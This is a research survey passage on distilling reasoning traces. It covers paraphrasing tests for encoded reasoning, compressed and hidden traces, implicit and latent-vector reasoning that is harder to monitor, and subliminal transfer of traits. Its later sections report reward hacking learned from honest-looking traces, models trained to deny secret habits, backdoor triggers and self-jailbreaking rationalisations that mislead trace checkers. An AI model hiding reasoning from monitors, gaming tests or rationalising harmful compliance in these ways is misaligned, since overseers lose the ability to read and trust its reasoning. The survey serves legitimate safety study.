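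Fabien Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, looked for encoded reasoning in an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 of the model's correct mathematical traces. He then fine-tuned two copies of the base model, from before its reasoning training, one on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases. On 1,500 test problems, the copy trained on paraphrases scored only about 1.4 percentage points lower.

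Two other students did badly. One learned from empty traces and the other from traces that only counted from 1 to 3,000, which gave that student more tokens to compute over but no reasoning. So the students needed the reasoning, though not its exact wording. They also needed fairly complete text. In a test with a smaller model, randomly deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, whether or not the trace had been paraphrased.

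The second student did only slightly worse, so the model's accuracy did not depend heavily on any code in the wording that this kind of paraphrasing removes.

The obvious objection is that the paraphrases may have kept the code. If the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and every bulleted list into a numbered one, the information would survive in a new form, and a student could learn to use it. A reader made this point in the discussion of Roger's post. Roger replied that the paraphraser had standardised much of the formatting and varied the rest at random, so it should have broken at least a fifth of the link between wording and meaning. If the loss is proportional to the share of the link that is broken, the most that wording could contribute is

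1.4 ÷ 0.2 = 7 points

Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. The figure of a fifth is Roger's judgement from looking at the paraphrases, not a measurement. He also notes that a small amount of readable reasoning might account for most of the 50 points.

Other kinds of code could also survive paraphrasing. A model might encode information in which example it tries, and a good paraphrase would keep that example. The paraphraser also came from the same company as the model and might have shared its habits, though Roger thinks this unlikely. The traces also came from a model that could reason at length, and a code would be more useful to a model under pressure to be brief.

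Paraphrasing did more damage in the experiment by von Recum and colleagues than in Roger's. It removed many expressions of doubt from their models' reasoning, whereas Roger's paraphrased examples kept changes of direction such as "This is wrong. Let's try something different." Roger had also trained his student on the paraphrased style, while their models had to continue from it without preparation. He considered paraphrasing each paragraph as the model wrote it, but merely asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks lowered accuracy by 7%, so a loss in that test would have been hard to interpret.

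### Shortening the trace

Training on long traces takes a lot of compute, and a student that learns from them also writes long traces. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested whether a student would learn as much from shortened traces. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-OSS-120B, on questions in mathematics, science, medicine and everyday knowledge. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, rewrote each trace, with instructions to keep the essential steps and the answer. The rewritten traces averaged between 8.6% and 21% of the original length.

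The researchers then trained four students with full fine-tuning or LoRA. The main experiment had 48 training runs. The table gives overall accuracy, in percent, after full fine-tuning. "Llama" and "Ministral" are the models that shortened the traces.

| Student | Qwen teacher: original | Llama | Ministral | GPT-OSS teacher: original | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
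| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 76.7 |

The original traces gave the best overall accuracy for every student, with both teachers and both training methods. Students trained on shortened traces kept 89% to 96% of that accuracy, but training was 2 to 7.6 times as fast, and the students' own reasoning was 3 to 19 times shorter. For many uses, those gains would be worth losing three to five points of accuracy with the 9-billion-weight student.

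Length alone doesn't explain the advantage of the original traces. GPT-OSS-120B's traces were about half as long as the Qwen teacher's, yet students learned at least as much from them. To check whether rewriting preserved anything useful, Griot and colleagues truncated the Qwen teacher's traces to the length of Ministral's rewrites. The smaller students usually learned less from the truncated traces than from the rewritten ones. The two larger students learned about as much from the truncated traces as from Ministral's rewrites, and no more than from Llama's, which were somewhat longer.

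Every student went through its training set once, so those given the original traces trained on three to eight times as many tokens as those given the shorter ones. The study did not give the other students more passes to make up the difference, so some of the advantage of the original traces may come from the extra training.

Even the student with 0.8 billion weights learned more from the original traces. Li, Yue and colleagues found the opposite for small students, but they used far fewer examples, and their short traces came from a different teacher instead of being rewritten from the long ones.

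Shortening the traces did the most harm in medicine. With full fine-tuning and the Qwen teacher, it lowered the three larger students' scores by 4.7 to 8.5 points there, compared with 1.4 to 4.0 in science. The researchers suggest this is because medical traces are full of drug names, doses and reasons not to give a treatment, little of which is redundant. The medical results are another reason to doubt that content hardly matters, since Li, Cao and colleagues drew that conclusion from mathematics alone.

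In the one exception in mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.2% after training on the Qwen teacher's traces as shortened by Llama-3.3-70B, but 67.1% after training on the originals. The test cut off every response at 8,192 tokens, and the student trained on the longer originals often reached that limit before giving an answer.

A student probably needs more of the trace than the 64-token summaries that Bi and colleagues gave to receivers, because it has to learn how to solve new problems.

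### Exact traces and summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, argues that protecting the exact traces matters for cybersecurity. To test this, the company had a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra do coding and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained one student on the full traces and an identical one on the summaries shown to users instead, and gave both light reinforcement learning.

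The results appear in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test. Scores are percentages at the largest reasoning budget OpenAI tried, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

| Stage | ExploitBench: summaries | ExploitBench: full traces | SEC-bench Pro: summaries | SEC-bench Pro: full traces |
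|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full traces scored higher on both tests. But the student trained only on summaries closed much of the gap on SEC-bench Pro after practising on its own, rising from 1.5% to 30.6%. With a much smaller budget of about 16,000 tokens, the summary-trained student scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% to 13.6%. This is probably because, as with Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics, a student taught to reason at length does badly when it has too few tokens to do so.

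OpenAI concluded that hiding exact traces limits how much of a model's ability others can copy. The experiment supports this for security work, but it used only one starting model. OpenAI plans to test others. The experiment can't show which part of the trace made the difference, because a summary is shorter than the trace, uses different words and leaves out many steps. Going by the other experiments in this section, the missing steps probably matter more than the wording.

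### Why developers hide traces

Part of the reason is commercial. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April 2026 about reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that Chinese companies had used their models' outputs as training data without permission. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million interactions, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. All three American companies considered such use a breach of their terms of service.

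Developers also give a safety reason. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, a copied model may have the abilities of the original without its safeguards. A student trained on traces of security work could learn to find weaknesses in software without learning to refuse requests to attack it. OpenAI's experiment gives this argument some support, because the teacher did only defensive tasks and the student still got better at exploiting weaknesses.

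Showing only summaries slows this kind of copying but does not prevent it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that student models could regain much of the benefit without the original traces.

An alternative is to show traces that are less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* does this by changing what the teacher writes. At a setting where the teacher still solved 80% of the problems, the students' accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. Most of the text still looked reasonable, but it contained odd fragments, such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. This is a milder version of what happened when Li, Cao and colleagues inserted steps from unrelated problems. Users still have something to read, but a trace that the developer has deliberately altered is a poorer record of the model's reasoning.

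### What hiding them costs

Andrew O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding reasoning traces because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. He accepts that traces are not always reliable, but says they often give the first sign of trouble, before the model has done anything destructive. A summary may still give this warning, but only if it includes the sentence that would have worried the user.

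The protections also make ordinary software harder to build. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's newer models discard their later reasoning if a program changes an earlier part of the conversation, such as by replacing old messages with a summary to save space. The model then has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. Anthropic introduced its own protections in October 2026 and said they wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It acknowledged that some developers had to redesign their software and that it charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's document has no figure for requests blocked by mistake.

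Outside researchers have a harder time making up for the loss. The developer can still read the full traces and look for signs of misbehaviour, but everyone else has to trust it to do so and to report what it finds. Roger could look for encoded reasoning because he had the original traces and the base model. Someone outside OpenAI trying the same test on GPT-6.2 Astra would have only summaries, and summarising would probably have removed any code in the original wording. Li, Cao and colleagues and Griot and colleagues avoided this problem by using open-weight teachers. If the most capable models stay closed, outsiders will have to assume that what they learn from open models also applies to closed ones, with no direct way to check.

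## Can the student learn to answer without writing out the reasoning?

A student can learn to answer directly when a task needs little reasoning or always follows the same procedure. On more varied problems, such as mathematical word problems, it loses much of the accuracy that written reasoning gives. A network can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token, and training doesn't raise that limit. Some newer designs raise it by letting the model reason at length in internal states instead of words.

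Skipping the written reasoning would save compute, because a student trained on long traces writes long ones itself, even when the answer is a single number. The methods below use reasoning in training and are meant to let the student answer without writing it out.

### Explaining as a separate exercise

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, answer questions and explain its answers. They then trained small models on two tasks. If the question began with one marker, the student had to give only the answer, and if it began with another, only the explanation. The loss was

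L = L_label + λ L_rationale

L_label is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the answer, L_rationale is the same loss on the explanation, and λ sets how much the explanation counts. Both tasks adjust the same weights, so training on the explanations can improve the answers. After training, the developer asks the model only for the answer. Hsieh and colleagues also considered giving the small model PaLM's explanation as input, which would be a hand-over. But then the large model would have to run for every question.

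The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of students with 220 million weights. The first two sets ask whether one statement follows from another.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Explanation, then answer, as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Two separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

On ANLI, a student with 770 million weights beat PaLM after training on 80% of the data, although PaLM had only about ten examples in its prompt.

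Students that explained themselves before answering did barely better than students that had never seen an explanation. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, because a bad explanation can lead to a bad answer. But the gains from the two-task method were small outside ANLI, and few of these questions need a long chain of steps. The explanations may have taught the student what to look for in a question without teaching it to work through the steps internally.

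### Keeping only the answers

In a 2024 method, developers had Llama-2-70B-chat work through questions in several steps, then fine-tuned the same model on the final answers alone. They had no answer key, so for questions with a short answer they sampled several attempts and kept the majority answer, or checked that the answer stayed the same when they reordered the options.

Models learned to answer without writing out the reasoning when the task was to ignore biased opinions or irrelevant details in a question, solve some simple puzzles, or judge which of two responses was better. On the judging task, the model trained on verdicts alone scored higher in all eight subject categories than the multi-step method it had learned from. The training largely failed on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems. Where it worked, the extra steps may mostly have corrected a bad habit, such as being swayed by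 an opinion in the question, which a model can learn to drop. A word problem requires intermediate numbers, which the model still has to compute even if it doesn't write them out.

### Deleting the steps one at a time

Implicit chain of thought is meant to move those intermediate numbers into the model's internal states. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version. The researchers trained a teacher to write out its steps and recorded some of its internal states as it wrote. They trained a second network to predict those states from the question alone, and a student to answer from them. The method raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers from 2% to 96%, but reached only 22% on GSM8K.

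Predicting the states is difficult when a problem has several solutions. If the teacher might write either 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, a network trained to come as close as possible to both will predict a state halfway between them, which matches neither calculation. For the word problems, the researchers had to add a way of choosing one solution.

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes a simpler method. They started with a model that already wrote out its steps, deleted tokens from the start of the trace a few at a time, and kept fine-tuning the model as the trace shrank. Their example is 12 × 34, split into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. The model writes every number with the units digit first because this makes the digits easier to predict.

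| Stage | Steps the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1 the model still needs the 8 for its final sum but no longer writes it down, so it has to compute the 8 internally. By stage 6 it computes every step internally. Each deletion makes the task suddenly harder, so the researchers occasionally removed a few extra tokens early to prepare the model for the next stage.

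The next table compares this method with writing out the steps and with training on answers alone. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model and task | Steps written out | Trained on answers alone | Steps gradually deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, nine-digit multiplication | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 41 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Medium, GSM8K | 44 | 17 | 35 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion weights), GSM8K | 74 | 28 | 31 |
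| Mistral (7 billion weights), GSM8K | 68 | 38 | 51 |

On nine-digit multiplication, the student was 11 times as fast as a model that wrote out its steps and almost as accurate. It did much worse on the GSM8K word problems, where Phi-3 scored only three points higher than when it was trained on answers alone. Multiplication is probably easier to internalise because the procedure never changes, while each word problem needs its own. The length of the reasoning can't explain the gap, because the multiplication traces were longer, at about 246 tokens compared with about 20 for GSM8K.

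GPT-2 Small could not internalise all the steps of multiplying eleven-digit numbers. A version that still wrote out some of the steps got more than 70% of the answers right, and was four times as fast as writing out every step.

GPT-2 Small could do nine-digit multiplication internally, yet it learned none of it from answers alone. Part of the difficulty is that the middle digits of a product depend on many digits of the question. In 12 × 34 = 408, the tens digit comes from 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which uses all four digits of the numbers being multiplied. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a model trained with implicit chain of thought and found that it had learned to combine the right distant digits. The paper concludes that ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to find these connections. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer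 Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single line, which puts digits that belong together far apart. When the digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, a network with only 321 weights can multiply by repeating a local rule. Under either explanation, GPT-2 Small didn't fail because it was too small.

More recent work suggests that a model may need to be good at written reasoning before it can manage with less of it. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that reasoning models can solve hard problems with little more computation than answering directly takes, and still outperform ordinary models. Ordinary models' performance collapses when they have to rely on their own reasoning instead of imitating reasoning from another source. Gradual deletion also starts from a model that can already write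 out every step.

### How much can happen between two tokens

In a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, information passes from earlier layers to later ones. The model can only get a late result back to the first layer by writing it down as a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this constraint to define a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations it can carry out without passing through something a person could interpret, such as a written token.

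To count it, they break the network down into operations on at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so together they count as one round. Adding four numbers therefore takes two rounds, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit computes a sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative.

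| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply, apply the function | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply, add four numbers, apply the function | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer. The work comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. With L layers, internal states of d numbers and a text of S tokens, and rounding each logarithm up, the depth is about

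L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Google's Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, states of 1,152 numbers and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Sheffield and colleagues counted more carefully and got 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had counted 4,490 for the same model under stricter rules about what counts as one operation. Both groups' counts are upper limits, because nobody has a practical way to find the shortest possible chain.

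Gemma 3 1B can carry out at most about 2,000 operations in sequence between one token and the next. Writing a trace of 1,000 tokens raises the total to nearly two million, and deleting the trace removes that gain. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the kind of training Deng and colleagues used doesn't change the network's depth, so a student can internalise only as much reasoning as fits within that depth.

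Multiplication is unusually well suited to answering without written reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a circuit can multiply numbers with a depth that grows only logarithmically with their length, since it can compute most of the partial products in parallel. The student also writes its answer one digit at a time, and each digit gives it another pass through the network. Other problems are probably much harder to solve this way. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve certain planning problems, in which each action has uncertain results that affect the next choice. The success with multiplication is therefore weak evidence that a model could learn to plan at length without writing anything down. However, these results describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, and we can't tell from them at what size a particular model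 will fail.

The limit rises slowly as developers build larger models of the usual kind. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that, on past trends, depth grows about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. None of the open-weight reasoning models they counted has a depth above 17,000.

Depth is a crude measure of how much reasoning a model can do internally. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 12,200 of its depth from a routine that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers and uses no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition. Their measure also counts written tokens as interpretable even if later training has made the trace hard to understand, so a low depth doesn't guarantee a readable trace.

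### Reasoning in vectors, with a separate writer

Sheffield and colleagues describe several designs that get around the limit by giving the model another way to send results back to its first layer. COCONUT, which Meta introduced in 2024, feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input, so 1,000 steps multiply the opaque depth by 1,000. Abstract chain of thought, from 2026, has the model reason in new tokens that have no meaning in any human language. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing each token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops.

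Some reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses loops. Its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, though the cause is unclear. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

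Liu, Chen and Woodruff (2026), in *JEPA-Reasoner*, went further and split the reasoning and the writing between two networks. The Reasoner produces a series of vectors, each computed from the ones before, and never sees the text. The Talker then turns the finished series into words. In simplified form, with rₜ for a reasoning vector and xₜ for a token,

rₜ = f(rₜ₋₁)  and  xₜ ~ g(rₜ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

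where ~ means that the Talker samples the token from the probabilities g. This is the usual split into reasoning and answer, except that the reasoning is no longer text. The Reasoner first learns to predict text like an ordinary model. Further training then teaches it to predict the vector that represents the next piece of text instead of the text itself. The researchers train the Talker last, with the Reasoner's weights fixed.

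The first equation contains no tokens, so a badly chosen word can't disrupt the reasoning that follows. A bad vector can still lead to errors in that reasoning, and the Talker can still get the final answer wrong.

To check which network did the reasoning, Liu and colleagues had a small version find routes through branching diagrams. The Talker received only the vectors for the route, not the diagram or the destination, and the system found the exact route 99.87% of the time. In another test, they gave the Talker the opening words of a sentence about Francis Bacon together with vectors from a passage about Jean-Paul Sartre, and it soon switched to writing about Sartre. So the Talker takes its content from the Reasoner, much as the receivers in hand-over experiments take theirs from the provider.

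The main result is a comparison on GSM8K between the full JEPA-Reasoner system, which has 0.9 billion weights, and an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. With five worked examples in the prompt, the ordinary model scored 20.7% and JEPA-Reasoner scored 39.4%. With eight, the scores were 20.8% and 51.9%. The advantage is large, but it comes from one test and one pair of small models. For comparison, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model that Lee and colleagues used scored 89.1% on GSM8K before they trained it.

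A more controlled test gave less favourable results. Both designs had to continue sequences of symbols produced by an artificial grammar, sometimes after the researchers had replaced part of the input with wrong symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct symbols at each of the next four positions.

| Input | Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | Ordinary transformer | 92.3 | 91.8 | 61.9 | 68.6 |
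| No errors | JEPA-Reasoner | 91.9 | 74.1 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 30% wrong symbols | Ordinary transformer | 64.0 | 54.4 | 40.1 | 45.2 |
| 30% wrong symbols | JEPA-Reasoner | 60.6 | 49.2 | 42.0 | 48.7 |

With clean input, the ordinary transformer was more accurate at every position. JEPA-Reasoner lost less accuracy as errors increased, but it became the more accurate model only at the third and fourth positions. Separating the two jobs made the system somewhat more robust on this task but less accurate on clean input.

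### What a reader gives up

If a student that writes its steps gets 12 × 34 wrong, a reader can see whether the mistake is in 12 × 4, in 12 × 30 or in the sum. A student that has internalised the steps gives only the answer, so a second model has nothing else to check, continue or learn from. The students that Hsieh and colleagues trained can still write an explanation on request, but they produce it separately from the answer, so it may be unrelated to how they reached that answer.

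Separating the Reasoner from the Talker has a similar drawback. The design stops errors in the text from reaching the reasoning, so the text can go wrong while the reasoning continues unaffected. In the grammar test, JEPA-Reasoner produced one vector for each token, so moving the reasoning out of words doesn't by itself make it shorter. The vectors are also of little use to any other model without a network trained to translate them, like the one Fu and colleagues built for caches.

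Researchers may be able to recover some of what is lost. Google DeepMind could often interpret the internal vectors of DiffusionGemma, one of its experimental text models. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace a written trace and expect them to work less well on larger models.

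## What else does a student inherit from its teacher's reasoning?

Keeping only the traces that end in correct answers does not reliably remove a teacher's unwanted traits. A trace can include reasoning about cheating and still end in an honest answer, and a student trained on such traces may cheat more. Some traits pass through text that doesn't mention them, mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model. These effects depend heavily on the models, the training method and the subject of the traces. In one test with a censored teacher, no detectable traits passed to the student.

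### Traits in unrelated text

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, reports that the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In the best-known version, the researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the rest. The student's training data didn't include the instruction about owls, but the student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

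Students also picked up misaligned behaviour, such as giving harmful answers, and the effect appeared with code and reasoning traces as well as numbers. But it seemed to require the teacher and student to share a base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Owls* that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested the effect on written reasoning. They told each of five models to love a particular animal and had it work through GSM8K's arithmetic problems. They removed the wrong solutions, as is usual, along with any that mentioned the animal, then trained the original model on the rest. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each model became to name that animal when asked for its favourite, averaged over several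 animals and over the course of training.

| Model | Neutral teacher | Biased teacher | Biased teacher, with liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.12 | +1.07 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.75 | +1.03 | −0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.01 | +0.32 | −0.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.03 | +0.86 | +0.32 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.04 | +13.32 | +4.14 |

Only Gemma changed a lot, and the change in the two larger Qwen models could be due to chance. The filters did not stop the transfer, but most of these models showed little of it. These were ordinary models writing short solutions, so a reasoning model's long traces might transfer more or less.

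Liminal training, the remedy in the last column, penalises the student for moving away from its original probabilities. The penalty is strongest at the start and then fades. Liminal training removed most of the effect. The average gain in arithmetic was 22.2 points instead of 23.0, although Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about a single small training step. The argument is easiest to follow if the student is trying to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any given text, this changes the teacher's outputs by about J d, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student's first step towards those outputs is then

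s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

d · s = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so whatever the text is about, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all if the text shows no difference between them.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the trait moves them by (2, 1). When the model writes numbers, its output rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output changes by 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the student's step is proportional to 5 × (3, −1) = (15, −5). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the overlap is still positive, at 2 × 15 − 1 × 5 = 25, which is 5². A student that started from other weights would have a different J, so the overlap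 would no longer be a square and could be negative.

The proof assumes that the student and teacher start out the same and that the student takes one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the proof guarantees nothing about a whole training run, in which the student may move far from where it began. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) therefore followed a small image-recognition network through many steps. The network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

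The student still recognised 55.3% of handwritten digits on average, when guessing would give about 10%. In 78% of its training steps, it moved very slightly in the direction of the trait. Removing that part of each step cut accuracy to 10.1%, but the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. Liminal training lowered accuracy only to 49.0%, so it may delay a trait without preventing it.

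It is less clear whether the proof explains what happens in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in language models trained with plain gradient descent, the method the proof describes. Transfer did appear reliably with Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

### How far the effect extends

The same study tested three open-weight models and found no transfer when training changed all their weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the effect needs LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. Before training, one Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions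 as the training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results too.

With LoRA, a student can inherit more than simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then used its answers to unrelated requests to train a copy of the original model. The copy's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and none with a man's name. Some transfers were stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its chosen tokens. On-policy distillation also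 uses the teacher's probabilities, but the study did not test it.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) studied 14 versions of a Llama model. Each had a secret habit, such as favouring Russia's interests, and had been further trained to deny it. Students trained on these models' ordinary conversations described the habit in an average of up to 65% of answers to direct questions, compared with 22% for the teachers. One habit, growing steadily more cheerful during a conversation, could not appear in the training data because each example contained only one reply. Its student still described it more than 80% of the time. A smaller Llama student with a different base described the habits only 18% of the time on average.

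Simple preferences can sometimes pass between model families. In the same paper, a Llama student picked up a love of a particular animal from a Qwen teacher. Mathematical solutions alone transferred little of this preference, so the researchers had to add ordinary conversations. They suggest that mathematics leaves a writer fewer choices for a preference to influence.

### Honest answers from dishonest reasoning

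A student can also pick up a trait that is visible in its teacher's reasoning. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* is a 2025 experiment on reward hacking, which means earning a reward without properly doing the task. GPT-4o-mini wrote short programs, and one of the test cases supplied with each problem was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating it as a special case. The researchers told the model to pass the tests by any means, but kept only honest solutions. They checked the 146 examples with a language model and by hand, then trained the same model on them without the instruction.

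The trained model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. About half of the training traces mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. In one trace, a test wrongly gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. The teacher noticed the mistake, considered a workaround, and then gave the correct program. The answer was honest, but training on the trace also taught the student to think about the workaround.

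The same examples raised cheating in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Every model still cheated more than it did when the training examples kept the original instruction. The effect also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the traces, so subliminal learning probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers did not train a student on the programs without the traces, which would have shown how much the reasoning contributed.

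Reasoning can also make bad behaviour sound acceptable. *Self-Jailbreaking* found that after harmless reasoning training, several models, including students of DeepSeek-R1, justify complying with harmful requests, for instance by assuming that a user who asks how to steal card details is a security tester. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that such justifications can mislead a smaller model that checks the trace. However, *Backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning* reports that models with a hidden trigger sometimes mention the trigger's influence in their reasoning.

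Including the reasoning does not always make the student worse. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad answers from another model, with an instruction asking for such answers. When later given the same instruction, the student gave misaligned responses 3.1% of the time after training on full traces and 6.3% after training on traces with the reasoning removed. In an earlier version, where the answers came from a model that had not reasoned first, it was 18.4%. A trace that shows why an answer is bad may help a student limit the behaviour to the situation that called for it.

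### A censored teacher

In the studies so far, researchers gave the teachers their traits. It is harder to show that a student inherited a trait its teacher already had. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models agreed with stereotypes in 10.5% of responses to ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for standard models. The difference could come from the teacher, or reasoning training may have weakened earlier safety training.

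Political censorship is easier to trace because DeepSeek's models avoid particular subjects. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), who work for the American AI company CTGT, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then asked the models about pairs of similar events, one a politically sensitive Chinese event and the other from elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from different companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The difference in scores within each pair separates avoidance of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss terrible events.

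On 76 pairs of political questions, the teacher scored 45.5 points higher for the Chinese events. The difference for the student, GPT-OSS-120B, was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 after. On all 152 pairs, which included economic events such as a bank freeze in Henan, the teacher's difference was 32.0 points, and the student showed no significant change from the original model.

The company that ran this study is promoting the models it tested, and the study covers only one teacher and one narrow field. Still, the design is careful, and the result fits the other evidence. The teacher and student came from different base models, which usually weakens subliminal learning. Financial problems rarely involve Tiananmen Square, so the traces probably contained few censored answers to copy. The censorship was also tied to particular subjects, like the habit of answering in French after a woman's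 name, which passed only in part even between copies of one model. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train an uncensored DeepSeek model on the same financial traces.

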